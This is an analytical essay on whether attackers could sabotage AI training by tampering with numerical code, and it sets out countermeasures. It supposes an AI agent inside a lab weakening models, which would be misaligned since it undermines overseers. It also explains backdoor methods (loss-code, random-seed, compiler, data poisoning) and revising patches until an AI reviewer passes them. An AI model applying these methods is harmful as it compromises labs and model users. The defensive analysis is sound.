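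One reply is that machine review is cheap enough to repeat on every change. Reviews in the October test cost between $0.02 and $5 each. Opus 5.5 averaged $0.44, and at that price, reviewing every commit in PyTorch 2.14 would cost about $1,300. Repeating a review can help because Sashiko may find a bug on one run and miss it on another.

The gains from additional reviews shrink quickly, however. Grok 4.6, GPT-6 sol and GLM 5.3 together found 89.8% of the flaws, but would have found nearly 99% if their mistakes had been independent. The other five models found only four more flaws. Additional reviews also produce more false alarms. Three independent reviews that each flag 2% of harmless patches would together flag almost 6%.

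Repeating reviews when a better model appears may be more useful. GPT-6 sol found 58 flaws that the earlier GPT-5.6 sol missed, and missed only four that GPT-5.6 sol found. A project could therefore recheck its most important numerical code, including patches it accepted years ago, with each new generation of models.

An attacker can run a public AI reviewer too, and revise a patch until the reviewer flags nothing. A clean review from a tool the author could have used is therefore weak evidence that the patch is safe. Projects can generate new test inputs after the patch arrives. They can also run one review without the author's description and comments, because these may bias a model toward judging a change safe.

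## Would an attacker gain enough from tampering with training numerics?

A patch that gets past people, tests and AI reviewers must still do enough damage to justify the effort. A public patch that makes training slightly worse probably isn't worth it, because its author can't choose whom it affects and it also harms the author's own side. Tampering from inside the victim's systems is more promising. Someone, almost certainly a government, built malware to falsify engineering simulations around 2005, and in 2024 ByteDance dismissed an intern for interfering with model training.

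### Wrong answers in explosion simulations

SentinelLABS's *fast16* (April 2026) gave the first public analysis of the fast16 malware, whose main parts have timestamps from the summer of 2005. The malware changed the numbers inside simulation programs rather than stealing or deleting data. It altered each program in memory as Windows loaded it and left the source code unchanged, so a code reviewer would have found nothing wrong. Comparing the code in memory with a clean copy would have revealed the change.

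SentinelLABS searched old software for the instruction patterns that fast16 looked for and found three likely targets, programs used for crash tests, structural engineering and water modelling. In May, Symantec's *Fast16* confirmed one of them, LS-DYNA, and added a similar program, AUTODYN. Both can simulate explosions. The malware acted only in simulations of high explosives, and its main tampering began when the simulated material reached a density of 30 grams per cubic centimetre, about 1.6 times the normal density of uranium. Symantec concludes that the attackers were targeting simulations of nuclear detonations.

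An earlier analysis fits this conclusion. Reversemode's *Inside Fast16's Physics Sabotage Engine* (2026) found the numbers 19, 48 and 60 in the malware but couldn't identify their unit. Uranium's normal density is about 19 grams per cubic centimetre, and 48 and 60 match densities in Symantec's later account.

In the part designed for LS-DYNA, fast16 multiplied the simulated stresses by a factor that fell steadily from 1 at a density of 30 to 0.01 at a density of 60. For a density ρ, the factor is

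1 − 0.99 × (ρ − 30) / 30

At a density of 31.5, the stresses were about 5% too low, and at 33 they were about 10% too low.

Nobody has published evidence of how the engineers reacted. Zero Day's *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests* quotes David Albright, a physicist who studies nuclear programmes. He thinks values 1% to 5% too low wouldn't have looked unusual, and that the engineers would have wasted time trying to fix a design that already worked. He doubts the false numbers ever affected a real device.

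Symantec is less sure that the changes went unnoticed. fast16 altered only some of several related values, so an expert might have noticed that they were inconsistent. The attackers also seem to have added support for an older version of the software after adding support for a newer one, perhaps because the engineers had gone back to the old version to avoid the strange results. The direction of the error is also unclear. Zero Day reports that the simulations would have seemed to fail, but in Symantec's test the simulated material compressed more than it should have.

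The fast16 malware also copied itself to other computers on the same network. SentinelLABS points out that repeating a calculation on a separate system would have exposed the sabotage, and that the malware's spread made this less likely. A lab that checks a training run by repeating it on the same cluster has the same weakness. The second run should use machines with different administrators and software installed from an independently checked package.

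There is strong evidence that a state built fast16, but weaker evidence about which one. The best clue comes from hacking tools leaked from the US National Security Agency in 2017, which included a list of instructions for operators who found other malware. The entry for fast16 reads, "Nothing to see here – carry on". Schneier on Security's *Fast16 Malware* (2026) describes the malware as almost certainly state-sponsored and probably American. Zero Day suggests the United States, Israel or another ally. Albright believes the target was Iran, although he can't rule out North Korea or possibly Syria.

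fast16 shows that a state was willing to invest years of expert work in small numerical errors. But a simulation of this kind answers a specific question, and an error of a few percent can change the answer. Training is more forgiving, because the optimizer computes a new gradient at every step and can correct part of an earlier error.

### The ByteDance intern

Fortune (2024) reported that ByteDance confirmed in October 2024 that it had dismissed an intern who had "maliciously interfered" with model training. The company said the intern tampered with one research project in June and July because he was unhappy with how the team shared its resources, according to TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024). ByteDance said official projects were not affected. Social media posts claimed that the sabotage involved more than 8,000 GPUs and cost over $10 million,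 which ByteDance called greatly exaggerated, according to the Chinese news site Ifeng's *被字节辞退实习生AI创业融资近3000万美元，叫板“AI教母”？* (2026).

ByteDance sued for 8 million yuan, or about $1.1 million. The court awarded 500,000 yuan for breach of contract but rejected the larger claim for damages and the demand for a public apology. ByteDance appealed, and the appeal was still pending when Ifeng published *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* on 13 October 2026.

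The former intern, Tian Keyu, gave his account in a podcast that month. He said another intern had been stopping colleagues' jobs, so he had an AI model write a program that stopped or stalled that intern's jobs. He said he did this about five times in ten days, and he denies "poisoning" any models.

Former colleagues published a very different account on the day the podcast came out. Ifeng counts three named witnesses, while the Chinese technology site Huxiu's *AI创业，道德有价值吗？* (2026) counts five. The witnesses say the sabotage lasted from March to the end of July and affected two projects. They describe altered PyTorch code, an optimizer that moved weights in the wrong direction, and data shuffling seeded from the clock so that nobody could repeat a failed run. These claims come from one side of the dispute. Ifeng confirmed that the witnesses it checked had worked at ByteDance, but this doesn't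 verify the technical details. Neither Tian nor ByteDance had responded to the new claims when Ifeng published its report.

The colleagues say they found the altered files by chance on 30 July, when someone examined the software on a machine that kept failing. The login records showed that only Tian and the machine's owners had used it. If this is right, telemetry had shown for months that something was wrong without identifying the cause. Comparing the installed PyTorch files with the official package before each job would have exposed the changes much sooner. The comparison has to run from an account that the people using the cluster can't change.

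Neither account describes sabotage that depended on a reviewer approving a patch. Tian already had access to the machines, which makes an attack much easier.

### Slowing a rival

An attacker who wants to slow a rival needs to cost it a meaningful amount of time. Suppose a lab's training compute grows by a factor of g each year, and a flaw wastes a fraction δ of it. The lab then reaches a given level of useful compute later by

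−ln(1 − δ) / ln g years

If compute grows fourfold a year, wasting 1% of it delays the lab by less than three days, 5% by about two weeks, 20% by two months, and half by six months. But larger errors are easier to find with other checks, even when the loss curve looks normal.

A flaw in public code also slows everyone who uses it. If the attacker's side and its rival both lose 5% of their compute, both fall back by two weeks and the gap between them stays the same. The attacker's side could fix its own copy, but any engineer who saw the fix could reveal the secret. If the two sides used different hardware, a flaw that affected only one make of chip would be more selective. Projects can guard against that by running the same numerical tests on every type of chip they support.

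### Wasting or discrediting a project

A saboteur may care more about making one project fail than about slowing the whole lab. A bug can do this by making a sound method look weak, as the accidental bugs in word2vec and DeepSpeed did. Before abandoning a promising method, a lab can repeat the decisive experiment with independently written code.

Failures that nobody can reproduce may do even more damage, because they take up the time of the most experienced engineers. The ByteDance witnesses describe intensive debugging from May to July, compared with the five days that other ByteDance engineers spent on an accidental race condition.

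Sabotage can keep doing harm after someone discovers it. Stuxnet was malware that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges. According to Zero Day, its discovery left Iranian engineers suspecting sabotage whenever something went wrong. A lab that found one malicious kernel might similarly have to recheck years of results. Saving checkpoints, with a record of the exact code that produced each one, would limit this work.

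An insider can choose which project to harm, but someone who writes a public patch can target one project only if that project depends on an unusual operation that few others use.

### Planting hidden behaviour

A backdoor makes a model behave normally until its input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase or pattern of pixels. A backdoored model could be far more useful to an attacker than a slightly weaker one. But a wrong sign or a biased rounding step doesn't specify a trigger or a response to it, so it can't create a backdoor by itself, and an attacker would need more elaborate code.

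Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2021), in *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, did this through the code that computes the loss. Their attacker supplies that code but never sees the training data or the finished model. The code creates altered training examples that contain the trigger, and then adds a second loss for getting the attacker's chosen answer on them:

total loss = a × normal loss + b × backdoor loss

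It adjusts a and b during training so that the model learns both tasks. In one experiment, a model that counted the people in a photo could secretly switch to identifying them.

This attack requires much more than changing a constant. The malicious code has to create the altered examples and run the model on them, which takes extra time and adds operations that a reviewer can see. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov propose recording a trusted version's operations and comparing them with those of the new version. They tested image and text classifiers, which are much smaller than today's largest language models.

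Changing only the random numbers would be harder to notice. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that an attacker can plant a backdoor this way in some simple models. In one, the first layer consists of random numbers, and training changes only the last layer. The attacker draws the random numbers from a distribution that looks like the usual one but contains a secret direction. Moving an input slightly in that direction changes the model's answer.

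Under a standard assumption in cryptography, nobody can efficiently distinguish this model from an honest one, even with access to all its weights and training data. But the proof doesn't cover large language model training, which normally changes the weights in every layer. A lab that controls the seed also has a simple defence. It can recompute the starting weights from that seed with independent code and require an exact match.

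An attacker can also use a compiler to add a backdoor. In *ImpNet* (2022), Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues had a malicious compiler do this while it translated a finished model into faster code. The training data and original weights were clean, so checking them wouldn't have revealed the backdoor. Random tests of the compiled model would almost certainly miss the trigger. A lab can instead inspect the compiled program for operations that the original model doesn't contain, or use equivalence checking where the tools support it.

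*Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (2025) shows that an attacker can backdoor a model without tampering with the compiler. The attacker chooses the model's weights so that a trigger in the input has no effect before compilation. Compilation changes the model's results slightly, and those differences are enough for the trigger to activate the backdoor. The attack worked on every triggered input in tests with six models and three compilers.

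That attack requires the attacker to supply the model and know how the victim will compile it, so it threatens people who download models more than a lab that trains its own. Testing the compiled model as well as the original is sensible, but a test without the trigger would still miss the backdoor. Models from unknown sources therefore need a trustworthy record of who trained them and how.

An attacker can plant a backdoor with less access by poisoning the training data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that about 250 malicious documents were enough for models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. The backdoor only made the models produce nonsense when the prompt contained the trigger, so this doesn't show that more complex behaviour would be as easy to plant. But publishing 250 web pages takes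 much less effort than getting a second loss function through code review. Labs can make poisoning harder by recording where each document came from and filtering out groups of documents that share an unusual phrase.

### Other ways in

An attacker who can run code on a build machine may not need a flawed patch. In January 2024, security researchers John Stawinski and Adnan Khan described how they had gained access to machines that built and tested PyTorch. They became contributors by fixing a typo, which allowed their next pull request to run code on those machines without approval. They then obtained credentials that could have let them alter PyTorch releases. They reported the problem, and PyTorch fixed it.

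The typo fix had no flaw for a reviewer to find, yet it led to much more power than a small change to a gradient would have. Projects can prevent this by requiring approval before any outsider's code runs and by using a fresh machine without valuable credentials for each test.

A real attack in December 2022 was simpler still. Someone uploaded a malicious package to Python's public package index under the name torchtriton, the name of a package that PyTorch's nightly test versions needed. For five days, people who installed those versions on Linux could get the malicious package, which collected files such as SSH keys. Pinning the source and exact hash of every package would have blocked the substitution.

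Malicious training code can also steal information. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report in *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* that compromised model code is enough to steal secrets, such as passwords for online services, from fine-tuning data. An attacker who could get such code into a lab might therefore prefer stealing secrets to slightly degrading training.

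The table compares the main options.

| Route | Access needed | Control over the effect | What could expose it | Could it pass as a mistake? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical flaw in a public patch | An account and a reviewer's approval | Low | Tests, proofs and later reviews of the public history | Yes |
| Numerical change by an insider | Permission to change code or machines | High | File comparisons and login records | Sometimes |
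| Code on a build machine | A break-in or a badly configured test system | High | Rebuilding the release elsewhere | Rarely |
| Poisoned data | A way to publish text that the lab collects | Moderate | Data filters and records of sources | Sometimes |
| Stolen credentials or weights | A break-in or an insider | High | Unusual logins and large transfers | Rarely |

The main advantage of planting a numerical flaw over stealing weights is deniability. Honest programmers often get a sign or a scaling factor wrong, but few people upload a lab's weights to an unknown server by accident. The main disadvantage is that the attacker gets nothing to keep, unlike stolen weights, which are useful immediately. The attacker benefits only while the rival runs the flawed code.

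Theft doesn't slow the victim down, though, so it can't replace sabotage for an attacker who wants to do that. An intruder with lasting access could do both, but sabotage might prompt an investigation that ends the spying. A government that learns a lot from its access would therefore have a reason not to tamper with the training run.

### Sabotage as deterrence

Some strategists still expect states to sabotage AI projects. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that a major power would spy on a rival's AI project and then try to disable it rather than let the rival gain decisive control, and that both sides would know this. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence. Their examples of sabotage include insiders who tamper with weights or data and hackers who quietly degrade training so that the finished model is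 disappointing. If covert sabotage failed, states could turn to more open cyberattacks or even physical attacks on data centres.

On this view, even a short delay can be valuable. If two states were weeks apart in a race for an important capability, a two-week delay could decide which got there first. fast16 gives this argument historical support, since Zero Day believes it was meant to gain time for negotiations with Iran. Quiet sabotage also carries less risk of war than bombing a data centre. A state might also accept lower odds of success than a criminal would, because it can pay for many attempts and protect the people who make them.

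However, a threat deters a rival only if the rival knows about it, so a flaw that nobody notices can delay a project but can't deter anyone from starting it. If the attacker reveals the flaw, the victim can fix it and check for others. Hendrycks and colleagues could reply that a state needs to show only that it has access, without revealing every method. But showing that it can stop a data centre would prove that access more clearly than raising the training loss by 0.003.

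A small numerical error is therefore better suited to secretly delaying a project than to deterrence. Even then, the attacker has to succeed repeatedly, because a two-week delay won't stop a project that has years to finish.

### What a public patch costs its author

Besides harming the attacker's own side, a malicious patch to public software may never reach the intended victim. Large labs often keep private copies (forks) of public software and write their own versions of the most important kernels. They may update a fork months after a public release or take only the changes they need.

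An illustrative calculation shows how quickly the odds fall. Suppose a flawed patch has a 30% chance of passing review and tests. If it passes, there is a 50% chance that the target's fork includes it, then a 50% chance that the main training run uses the affected code, and then a 50% chance that nobody repairs it first. The chance that the attack works is

0.3 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0375

or a little under 4%. Multiplied by a delay of two weeks, that gives an average gain of about half a day. The probabilities are guesses, and a patient attacker could submit several patches, but each new one would also be another chance to get caught.

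The attacker also has to spend a long time earning trust. The xz backdoor took more than two years of work, and its author wanted access to servers, which is worth much more than making a model slightly worse. A contributor who had become that trusted in PyTorch would probably use the position for something more valuable.

If the project merges the patch, its history keeps the changed lines, the date and the account name. Reviewers can examine them again years later with better tools. If they found one suspicious patch, they would also check everything else from the same account, as Linux kernel maintainers did with the University of Minnesota's contributions. fast16 left no such public record, and its first public analysis came 21 years after its developers compiled it.

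Some of these drawbacks are smaller than they look. An account name needn't identify a real person, and an error can reach a private fork many years after it was introduced. The race in PyTorch's embedding kernel, for example, was seven years old when it disrupted a run at ByteDance. A single flaw in public code could reach hundreds of organisations without the attacker breaking into any of them. An attacker who wanted to hold back the whole field rather than a particular rival wouldn't mind the imprecise targeting.

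That attacker would have the best reason to try a public patch. But the damage would have to stay small to escape notice, and anyone who fixed the flaw could publish the fix for everyone at once. Labs can shorten the exposure by promptly sharing confirmed numerical bugs and recording which releases each training run used.

### From inside the lab

An insider avoids most of the problems with a public patch. Someone with access to a lab's private code can choose one run, see which kernels it uses, and make a change just before it starts. The change needn't affect anyone else or appear in a public history. An outside attacker could do much the same with a stolen account that had the right permissions.

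The insider can also watch the investigation. The ByteDance witnesses say Tian attended the meetings where they discussed the failures. Whether or not that account is right, a lab can protect itself by having a small separate group investigate unexplained failures, using logs that the project's members can't edit.

Insiders risk more than outsiders, because a lab can trace a change to the few people who had access. The punishment can also be severe. National Business Daily's *北京首例破坏AI模型刑案落槌* (2026) reports that an algorithm engineer received five years and ten months in prison in Beijing's first criminal case over damage to an AI model. The headline describes that case as deletion. A small numerical error would be easier to present as an accident, especially if it went through normal review.

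The threat of prison may not deter an insider who works for a foreign government or acts out of anger, and it would not deter an AI agent. An agent that writes training code inside a lab has much of an insider's access and can make many more changes than a person can. To weaken a model, it wouldn't have to win the trust of strangers or wait for a public release.

Labs therefore have more reason to protect their private training code than the risk from public patches alone would give them. They can require a second person to approve every numerical change, including changes from agents, and refuse to start a large run unless the installed files match the approved ones. Together, these measures force an insider to show the change to a reviewer, though neither proves that the arithmetic is right.
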